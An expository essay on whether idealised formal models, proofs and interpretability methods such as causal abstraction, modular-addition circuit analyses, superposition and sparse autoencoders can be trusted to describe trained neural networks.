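# Can idealised formal models be applied to trained neural networks?

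## Designed systems, trained networks and what a proof covers

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by optimisation, changing them little by little until the function's outputs fit a set of data. People now use such networks to recognise images, write software and hold conversations, and those who depend on them want to predict what they will do. One way to predict a system's behaviour is to reason from a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system's parts, the algorithm it runs or the environment it works in. Nearly all formal models are idealised, meaning that they leave out or distort features of the real system to make exact reasoning possible. A conclusion about the model holds for the real system only if those omissions and distortions don't affect it.

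Engineers who design a system, such as a bridge or an operating system, write down what each part is for before they make it. This gives them good grounds for thinking that the simplifications in an idealised model of the system do no harm. Nobody writes such a document for a trained network. Researchers therefore disagree about when an idealised model, such as a model of an algorithm inside the network or of a rational agent, is true of the network in any useful sense. They also disagree about how much anyone can prove about what a large network will do.

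### How a network computes

A neural network is built from simple functions called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear rule. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so it outputs 1. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so it outputs 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, wrote that the leading networks of the time had over 100 billion parameters.

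If the task is small enough, a person can design a network by setting its parameters by hand. For example, two neurons can compute the absolute value of a number x, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. One neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones, and checking the designed network takes two lines.

To train a network, the programmer chooses the number of layers and neurons, sets the parameters at random, and picks a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. The computer uses calculus to find the direction in which a tiny change to all the parameters lowers the loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats the process many times. This procedure is called gradient descent, and no one decides what a particular neuron is for at any stage. After training on examples of absolute values, a network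 of fifty neurons might approximate |x| with fifty slanted pieces whose errors nearly cancel, with no part that one could label "negative inputs".

People design a network's architecture, loss and training procedure, but not the computation that training produces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that networks are grown rather than built. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding the mechanisms inside it.) They also find it odd that researchers typically do not know how a network does its task, even though they can read every weight, repeat every run exactly and change any neuron at will.

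### Idealisation and the pendulum

The pendulum illustrates what makes an idealised model trustworthy. For a pendulum of length L at an angle θ from the vertical, the angular acceleration is −(g/L) sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because this equation is awkward to solve, physicists replace sin θ with θ. The simplified equation is easy to solve and gives a period of T₀ = 2π√(L/g), however wide the swing.

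The replacement is false at every angle except zero. But the fuller equation also gives the size of the mistake. If θ₀ is the widest angle of the swing, in radians, the period is

T = T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …).

At an amplitude of 20 degrees, a pendulum's true period is about 0.8% longer than the simple formula gives, and at 90 degrees it is about 18% longer. A clockmaker can therefore accept the formula for the narrow swing and reject it for the wide one without building either pendulum. Whether 0.8% is good enough depends on the clock. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, discuss the same approximation in astronomy and argue that this dependence on purpose does not make the judgement arbitrary, because whether the instruments can detect the error is a fact about the instruments.

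The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes Aristotelian idealisation, which strips away properties thought irrelevant, from Galilean idealisation, which distorts deliberately, as when a model of an ice rink has no friction. The line between them is blurry. Some philosophers hold that stripping away properties leaves a description that is incomplete but true, whereas Nancy Cartwright allows that it can leave a false one, for instance by neglecting a factor that has a causal effect. The encyclopedia also reports John Norton's distinction between approximating, as in saying that a pendulum has a period of roughly two seconds, and idealising, which introduces a second, imaginary system to stand for the real one. A point mass on a weightless string, used to reason about the pendulum, is such a system, and so is an algorithm that researchers attribute to a network.

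In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into theories and finds little agreement about what justifies it. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue in *Idealization* (2014) that different types have different justifications. Galilean idealisation makes a problem tractable for now. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the few factors that make the difference. Multiple-models idealisation uses several models side by side, each with its own distortions. The claim that a network runs a certain short algorithm looks like minimalist idealisation.

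 It amounts to saying that everything else in the weights hardly matters, and researchers can test that.

The best-known account of justification is Ernan McMullin's, from 1985. He held that a Galilean idealisation is justified if adding back the complexities it left out improves the predictions. Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. When Arnold Sommerfeld included it, the predicted energy levels improved, and Bohr's model turned out to be the limit for slow electrons. McMullin was answering Cartwright's earlier argument that explanation in physics has little to do with truth. Critics replied that he asked for too much. Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* argues that some distortions run through a whole model, so scientists cannot remove them one at a time. Others objected that scientists never have the complete description to which McMullin's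 procedure seems to lead. Luo and Chua accept this last objection and propose a weaker requirement. On their account, an idealised model gains support when it comes close, in the relevant respects, to something more realistic, which may be a better model or a set of measurements.

### What could play that role for a network

A trained network's weights and the rules for combining them determine every output, so a complete description of the network already exists. Researchers lack an equivalent of the series for the pendulum's period, a result that would connect a short, understandable model to those weights and give the size of the error.

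The closest example comes from the theory of very wide networks, which Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) discusses in *Position*, a paper on research methods in machine learning. In the limit of infinitely many neurons per layer, gradient descent behaves like a much simpler method in which the network's features never change. The theory predicts that real networks will follow this simpler method early in training, more closely the wider they are, and then diverge from it as their features start to change. Lee and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in 2019 and saw the early match. Width affects how accurate the approximation is, much as the angle does for the pendulum. But the limit also removes the learning of internal representations, which Roberts and Yaida regard as the source of deep networks' power. They use infinite width only as a starting point for corrections. This kind of theory also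 doesn't identify which algorithm a particular network has learned.

Researchers mostly have to rely on measurement for that, and a concept from Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* helps specify what the measurements must establish. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a board with two kinds of counter, where each counter moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they did so in any real one. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon "link uncertainty". She is concerned with scientists who use a network to model something else, such as disease. When the network itself is being explained, the evidence must connect the proposed algorithm to the network.

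Matching outputs is weak evidence for that link. Sullivan describes a recursive and an iterative program that compute the same factorials by different processes, and uses them to argue that such differences often don't matter. They don't matter to a climate scientist who just needs a factorial, but they matter a lot to someone who wants to know what the program is doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

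### A system with a proof: seL4

seL4 is a clear example of a system for which proof works. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to the machine. Its developers began with a specification, which *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021) defines as an unambiguous description of desired behaviour. They then formally verified the kernel, meaning they proved mathematically that its code always behaves as the specification says.

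The developers' paper, *seL4*, reports a machine-checked proof that runs from the abstract specification down to the C code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof required 200,000 lines of handwritten script, or about 27 for each line of verified code. Design, documentation, implementation and verification together took about 25 person-years, including a lot of new research. Trustworthy Systems later estimated that critical verified software costs $200–400 per line of code, which would be $2–3.5 million for a kernel of this size.

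The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The project later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The proof still assumes that the cache handling, handwritten assembly and boot code are correct, and people have reviewed these by hand.

Some outside evidence suggests that proofs of this kind make software more reliable. The seL4 project quotes a team that tested C compilers with random programs, including CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. In about six CPU-years of testing, the team found no case where the version of CompCert then under development produced wrong code. CompCert also lacked a class of bugs that the team had found in every other compiler it tested. The seL4 developers still test their kernel, partly because the proof assumes that some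 of the code is correct.

Researchers usually want a program, called a verifier, to prove properties of networks. A verifier takes a network and a property and tries to settle whether the property holds for every allowed input. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. The two-neuron network for |x| shows the difference. Inputs between −1 and 1 never give an output above 1, but a quick verifier that bounds each neuron separately can't prove this. It finds that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so it can only conclude that their sum lies between 0 and 2. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. A slower verifier can prove the property by treating x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately, since only one neuron is active in each case and the output is at most 1. But every ReLU neuron can be on or off, so n neurons may require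 up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 neurons, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Where a guarantee can fail to transfer

A guarantee consists of a proved statement and the assumptions it rests on. Even if the proof is correct, the guarantee can fail to apply in the real world in three ways: the object, the property of interest or the environment may differ from the one in the proof.

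A proof may cover a different object from the one in use. The first seL4 proof covered C code, but the processor runs binary code, and a faulty compiler could have introduced errors when translating one into the other. A proof about a network often treats the network's numbers as exact, but the chip rounds them. If the proof is about an idealised algorithm that researchers believe the network runs, the gap is far wider and is also called link uncertainty.

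A proof may establish a different property from the one people wanted. The seL4 proof shows that the code matches its specification, so it does not rule out harmful behaviour that the specification permits. This problem is manageable for a kernel, because its developers can say exactly what it should do. It is much harder for a network that has to recognise pedestrians or avoid giving dangerous advice. Nobody has a formula that identifies pedestrians from pixel values, so researchers prove a property they can write down and hope it is close to the one they want.

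The environment may differ from what a proof assumes. In his lecture, Heiser lists a justification that the system's use meets the assumptions as one of the things that make a system trustworthy. This has to be checked for as long as the system runs. A kernel's environment is mainly hardware, but the environment of a network that drives a car includes weather, dirty sensors and other drivers. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal would address this with an explicit mathematical model of the world, which would also have to be correct.

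### Proof and testing

The usual alternative to proof is to run the system many times and count failures. Suppose the system fails with probability p on inputs drawn at random from some source. The chance that N independent inputs produce no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/N. So after N inputs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. Bounding the rate at one in a thousand takes about three thousand such inputs, and bounding it at one in a million takes about three million. Even with the tighter bound, a service that answers a billion requests could still fail a thousand times.

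Testing has an advantage over proof because the tester can run the deployed system itself, on its own chips, instead of an idealised model, and needs no theory of how the system works inside. But the 3/N bound holds only for inputs from the source the tester sampled. It no longer applies if the users change, and it doesn't help against an attacker who searches for inputs that cause failures, because the attacker does not sample at random. A proof covers every allowed input, including those an attacker would find, which is why people keep trying to prove properties of networks despite the effort involved.

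### Two views of what a network is

Some researchers think that mathematics should be able to explain trained networks, since a network is an ordinary computation. Roberts and Yaida compare the problem to explaining steam. Statistical mechanics derived the large-scale behaviour of gases from the motion of countless molecules while the existence of molecules was still controversial. The small-scale rules of a network are known exactly, and physics suggests that systems with very many components often become simpler at large scale. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, goes further and holds that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. Roberts and Yaida's book works out its calculations in full but does not print the experimental checks, so readers have to trust that the calculations agree with real networks or run the comparison themselves.

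Others think of a trained network as something found, which calls for an experimental science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the people who study it to naturalists. Diaz-Rodriguez complains that theorems about idealised limits rarely give predictions that can be checked on a real network, and wants researchers to start from a hypothesis about mechanism and design an experiment to expose it. The complaint comes from a position paper, which gives examples of the problem but does not measure how common it is. In its wide-network example, a theorem did lead to a successful test.

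I think the disagreement is partly about what kind of regularity people hope to find in networks, and some of these hopes assume more than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms inside networks, and say that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if they can't. Roberts and Yaida need only statistical regularities across many neurons, which could exist even if no one could follow the particular algorithm. A verifier that works through every case needs neither kind of regularity, but for a large network it would need more computing time than is available.

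## Modular addition: does the network run the algorithm attributed to it?

A small network that adds is a standard test case for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms inside networks. Addition suits this purpose because mathematicians know several ways to do it and the task can be small enough for researchers to run the network on every possible input. Researchers who look for such algorithms usually start from working assumptions set out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They assume that a network's activations, the numbers its neurons output on a given input, store the variables of a computation. They also assume that successive layers combine these variables in structured groups of components, or circuits, which together carry out the algorithm.

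The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime, and give the remainder after dividing the sum by p. With p = 7, the sum 5 + 4 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. This works like a clock numbered 0 to 6, where four hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Its first layer, the embedding, turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then gathers information about a and b in proportions it calculates from the input. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result, and a final matrix turns the neurons' outputs into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest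 score.

The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The network must have learned something general, because a lookup table of the training pairs could not have answered the other 70%.

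According to Nanda and colleagues, it learned to add by rotating. Pick a whole number k, set w = 2πk/p, and place each number a on a circle at the angle wa. The embedding supplies the coordinates of the two inputs, which are cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and neuron layers then combine them using the usual trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

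sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the final matrix computes

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).

A matrix can do the last step because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c and can serve as weights. The result reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which means c is the right answer. The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn returns a point on the circle to where it started.

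Suppose p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1. The correct answer, c = 2, scores cos(2π × 7/7) = 1, while c = 3 scores cos(2π × 6/7), or about 0.62. The score for c = 1 is also about 0.62, and the other four candidates have negative scores. The lead of 0.38 is large, but with p = 113 the runner-up would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several values of k, because the right answer scores 1 for every k while the scores of the wrong answers vary. Even for p = 7, adding k = 2 raises the score of c = 2 to 2 and lowers that of c = 3 to 0.40. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

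### The evidence from the weights

Part of the evidence is that the formula closely fits the network's scores. A sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies, with one adjustable coefficient for each, explains 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million scores. Inside the network, the final matrix uses ten combinations of neurons, and multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explain 93% to 98% of their variance.

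The team also removed parts of the network's computation to test which ones its performance depended on. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, whereas removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten combinations of neurons raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the ln 113, or about 4.73, that guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give.

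These experiments test the rotation algorithm as a minimalist idealisation of the network. The improvement in the loss suggests that the parts of the network the algorithm omits are mostly noise. It also shows that the formula is not an exact copy of the network, since the formula adds slightly better. A simple expression in a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but fitted the other 79 less well.

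### The clock and the pizza

Soon afterwards, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in a different way. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give every position the same weight. The fixed attention layer could therefore add the embeddings of a and b but not multiply them. Both networks learned the task. Zhong and colleagues call the rotation algorithm the "clock", and attribute a new algorithm, the "pizza", to the network with fixed attention.

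The pizza algorithm begins with the midpoint between the two inputs on the circle, which is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre. A midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so the network has to ignore its sign. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then doubles the angle, and the score for answer c comes out as roughly

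|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both have the answer 2, and the clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. A network can make up for this by using several circles that give low scores to different pairs. Zhong and colleagues found that the fixed-attention network was 32.8% accurate when left with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

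The fixed-attention network's scores depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the ordinary network's scores depended on it much less. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

A figure of 75% is high for the wrong algorithm, and it would have looked like a good fit to someone who had never considered the pizza algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that clock terms explain 81% of the variance in artificial scores generated from the pizza formula. This follows from the formula's extra |cos| factor, which depends on the distance between a and b. Over all distances, |cos| averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the best-fitting clock explains (2/π)² ÷ (1/2) = 8/π², or about 0.81, of the variance. It is more informative to test whether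 a rival algorithm's terms improve the fit. Adding pizza terms raises the share of variance explained by 0.19 for the artificial pizza scores, but by no more than 0.0012 for the trained networks in that study.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of the attention between the two extremes. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as the networks got wider. However, the comparison covers only networks whose embeddings formed circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left it to future work to find out how those networks add.

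### One algorithm or two

Two later papers dispute that the clock and the pizza are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the trained networks of Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the sums that enter them, before the ReLU rule. In both the "clock" and the "pizza" network, these sums formed a flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle, whereas a clock should have produced a circle. The team found the same similarity in a statistical study of 703 networks. They also proved that the clock's representation cannot arise if the neurons follow a certain simple sine-wave form and treat the two inputs alike. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice.

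That conclusion is about the first layer of neurons, while Zhong and colleagues' best evidence concerns the final scores. Both sets of measurements could be right, because two networks can share an early representation and process it differently later. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Nanda and colleagues' account of where the multiplication happens is doubtful, even though their formula fits the scores well.

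McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more abstract algorithm that covers both the clock and the pizza. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the answer is the only candidate in every set. In the example with p = 7, the frequency k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and k = 2 to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both sets. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of p, and the team confirmed this for many values of p. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

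Whether a network runs a given algorithm depends on how much detail the algorithm includes. The claim that these networks combine several frequencies until only the right answer scores highly is fairly safe, but the more detailed claim that they multiply sines and cosines in the attention layer is riskier.

The choice of mathematics can also hide an algorithm. Networks that multiply modulo p had seemed harder to interpret than networks that add, because they appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing them with the wrong waves. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹, which leaves the same remainder as 3³, namely 6. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding the exponents modulo 6. Analysis with waves that follow the exponents shows that the network uses only a few frequencies and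 reduces multiplication to addition.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

The evidence so far relies on formulas specific to modular addition. Causal abstraction is a more general definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, and it comes with an experimental test. To see how the test works, suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and someone proposes that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c.

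1. Write the proposal as a small program with s as an intermediate variable.
2. Choose the part of the network that supposedly stores s, for example twenty neurons in one layer.
3. Run the network on 5, 4 and 8, for which s = 9, and record the activations of those neurons. Then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values.
4. Compare the output with that of the program when s is set to 9, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

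If the network outputs 12, the proposal has passed one test. An output of 6 would suggest that the chosen neurons play no part in the sum. An output of 13 would suggest that they store b + c, and 17 would suggest that they store the whole sum. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction, which is called interchange-intervention accuracy. This test is stricter than comparing outputs without the swap, because a network can correctly add 1, 2 and 3 to get 6 and still not give 12 after the swap.

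A network may spread s over a whole layer instead of storing it in a separate set of neurons. In that case, researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that stand for s, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. Most researchers use linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, though, and a network might store information nonlinearly.

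### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that every output is reachable from some activations. The three-number example gives a sense of why. Because different inputs produce different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can work out a, b and c from them, calculate a + b itself, and put the result in a coordinate labelled s. After a swap, the inverse of the map can produce activations that make the network output 12. The network therefore passes every test even though the map did the addition.

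The team showed that this can happen in practice. They tested untrained language models, with random weights, on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. With flexible maps, the models matched an algorithm for the task in 100% of swaps. Flexible maps also removed differences between layers that earlier researchers had found with linear maps and might have taken as a clue to where the network computes the answer.

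Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a similar problem without any exotic maps. They trained networks on logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this from simpler operations in more than one way. It can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it can check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

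Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit. More than one algorithm passed every swap test, and a single algorithm could pass at more than one location in the network. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way but differ in the algorithm or its location. Many of the explanations they found were incompatible by this definition, and the usual criteria gave no reason to prefer one to another.

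Some researchers have since looked for the same problem in networks with far more than six neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of pretrained language models from three families, covering every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would select. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

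Separately trained networks can also differ from one another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained thirty small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. It then found the smallest set of neurons in each network that carried the answer in over 90% of swaps. The set had two neurons in ten networks, three neurons in nineteen and four neurons in one. These sizes depend on the 90% threshold, and training can move a network across a threshold without changing its accuracy.

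Some of the variety comes from the search method. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains, researchers can look for important components by damaging them in a working run or by restoring them in a damaged run. If two components can each do the job alone, damaging one has no effect because the other takes over, but restoring either one repairs the output. If the job needs both, damaging either one harms the output, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. So two careful teams using different methods could report different circuits for the same network.

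### Ways to choose between explanations

The simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. They agree that this prevents their result, since a linear map is too limited to compute the algorithm itself. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks don't always do so. Researchers who allow any map will find algorithms that aren't there, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss a real one. The restriction also wouldn't decide between the competing explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, which passed the tests without elaborate maps.

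Another reply is to prefer simple explanations, counting the map as part of the explanation. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so a map's complexity seems to carry information about what the network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list simplicity among the most important qualities for deciding between explanations, along with being hard to vary, which means that small changes to an explanation make it worse. They were responding partly to a dispute over networks that combine permutations, where two teams gave inconsistent accounts of the same model. They favour methods that turn explanations into proofs, and they point out that different measures of simplicity, such as the number of parts or the length of the description, can rank explanations differently. Nobody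 has settled how large a gain in accuracy justifies a given increase in the map's complexity.

Researchers can also test explanations on inputs that were not used to find them, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend. Many explanations would do badly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and that some explanations look faithful on the original examples but fail on others. New inputs would expose a map that had memorised the old ones, but not one that had learned to calculate a + b, since it would be right on the new inputs too. So this test works best when combined with a limit on the map.

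Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it helps people predict or control the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the standard definition of causal abstraction for making a match all or nothing, and suggests measuring how far an explanation is from the network's actual values. An explanation would then come with a known error, as the pendulum formula does, but researchers could not use the measure to choose between two equally close algorithms.

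### Networks compiled from known programs

In the cases above, nobody knows the true algorithm independently of the methods that are supposed to find it. Researchers can get around this by constructing a network from a program. Tracr does this for transformers. It takes a program written in a small special-purpose language and calculates weights that make a transformer run it. Because the network is designed this way, researchers already know its algorithm and can check whether an interpretation method recovers it.

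A method that works on compiled networks may not work on trained ones. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, compiled standard graph algorithms into graph neural networks, which process data about points and the links between them, and compared them with networks trained on the same tasks. They describe compiled solutions as sparse, with most weights at zero, and learned ones as often dense. They also argue that training favours algorithms that do many steps in parallel. Breadth-first search, which explores all the neighbours of a point together, was easier to learn than depth-first search, which follows one path at a time. Compilation can produce either, so a set of compiled networks may contain algorithms that training would rarely produce.

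Saldyt and Kambhampati describe an example from ALTA, another compiler for transformers, in which the choice of algorithm affects the answers. The task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One program reads the digits in order and changes its answer at every 1, which works for strings of any length. Another adds up all the digits at once and checks whether the total is odd, but its compiled version does not work for every length. The trained transformers behaved like the second program. In modular addition, researchers can check all 12,769 sums, so they can confirm that the network is right without knowing which algorithm it runs. Strings can be any length, so predictions about strings longer than those tested depend on identifying the right program.

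## Two theories of representation tested on trained transformers

To say which program a network runs, researchers also have to say how the network stores the program's variables. In modular addition they could look for circles, because the mathematics of the task suggested them. Nobody has a list of the variables in a language model, so researchers have turned to general theories of how networks represent information. The theory of superposition explains how a layer could represent more things than it has neurons. A theory of optimal prediction describes what a network has to keep track of to predict a sequence well.

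### Superposition in a toy model

In large language models, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They suppose that a network represents features, which are properties of the input such as a mention of a famous person, and that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. The activations of a layer with n neurons are n numbers, which define a point in n-dimensional space. Only n directions in that space can all be at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore represent many more features than it has neurons, if it can tolerate some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

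They trained very small networks to see whether it happens. The input x is a list of feature values, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list, Wx, and then tries to reconstruct it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network uses the same direction to encode and decode each feature. b is a list of biases. Training adjusts W and b to bring x̂ close to x, giving more weight to errors on important features.

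How the network represents five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how rarely they are active. When the features are usually active, the network represents the two most important ones in a dimension each and drops the rest. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network keeps four, arranged in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

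We can see why the pentagon works with some arithmetic. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, neighbours overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the others by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. When only one feature is active, with a value of 1, and the biases are zero, the network computes 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two before applying the ReLU. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, and a small negative bias can remove much of the 0.31. Without the ReLU, every overlap would add to the error, and Elhage and colleagues explain that storing more features than dimensions never improves such a network.

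The pentagon fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, the network outputs only 0.19 for each of them, and 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive. But if each feature is active independently 10% of the time, two or more are active on only 8% of inputs. If each is active half the time, that happens on 81% of inputs, and sharing dimensions is no longer worthwhile.

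Elhage and colleagues also found that a network can compute with features in superposition. They trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The hand-built design for |x| needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained networks handled more features than they had neurons, with some error. This led them to suggest that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. The larger network is an idealisation in Norton's sense, an imaginary second system that stands for the real one.

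The team doubted how much of this would carry over and thought the neat geometry was probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. The geometry changes when the features aren't uniform. If one of the five features becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network drops the rare feature. Features that always occur together tend to get perpendicular directions if there is room, and otherwise lie side by side or merge into one.

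### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a network's features because it might let people show that the network has no mechanism for some harmful behaviour, such as deliberate deception. One route they proposed was to train the network normally and then search for the feature directions. Most researchers who took this route used sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to try them on language models, and other teams later scaled them up to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

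A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network. It takes the activations a from one layer of the language model and turns them into a much longer list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, called latents, most of which are zero. It then reconstructs the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents. A typical autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, whose activations are lists of 2,304 numbers, has 73,728 latents. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers look at the text passages that activate it most. They usually have another language model write an explanation, then score how well the explanation predicts where the latent is active.

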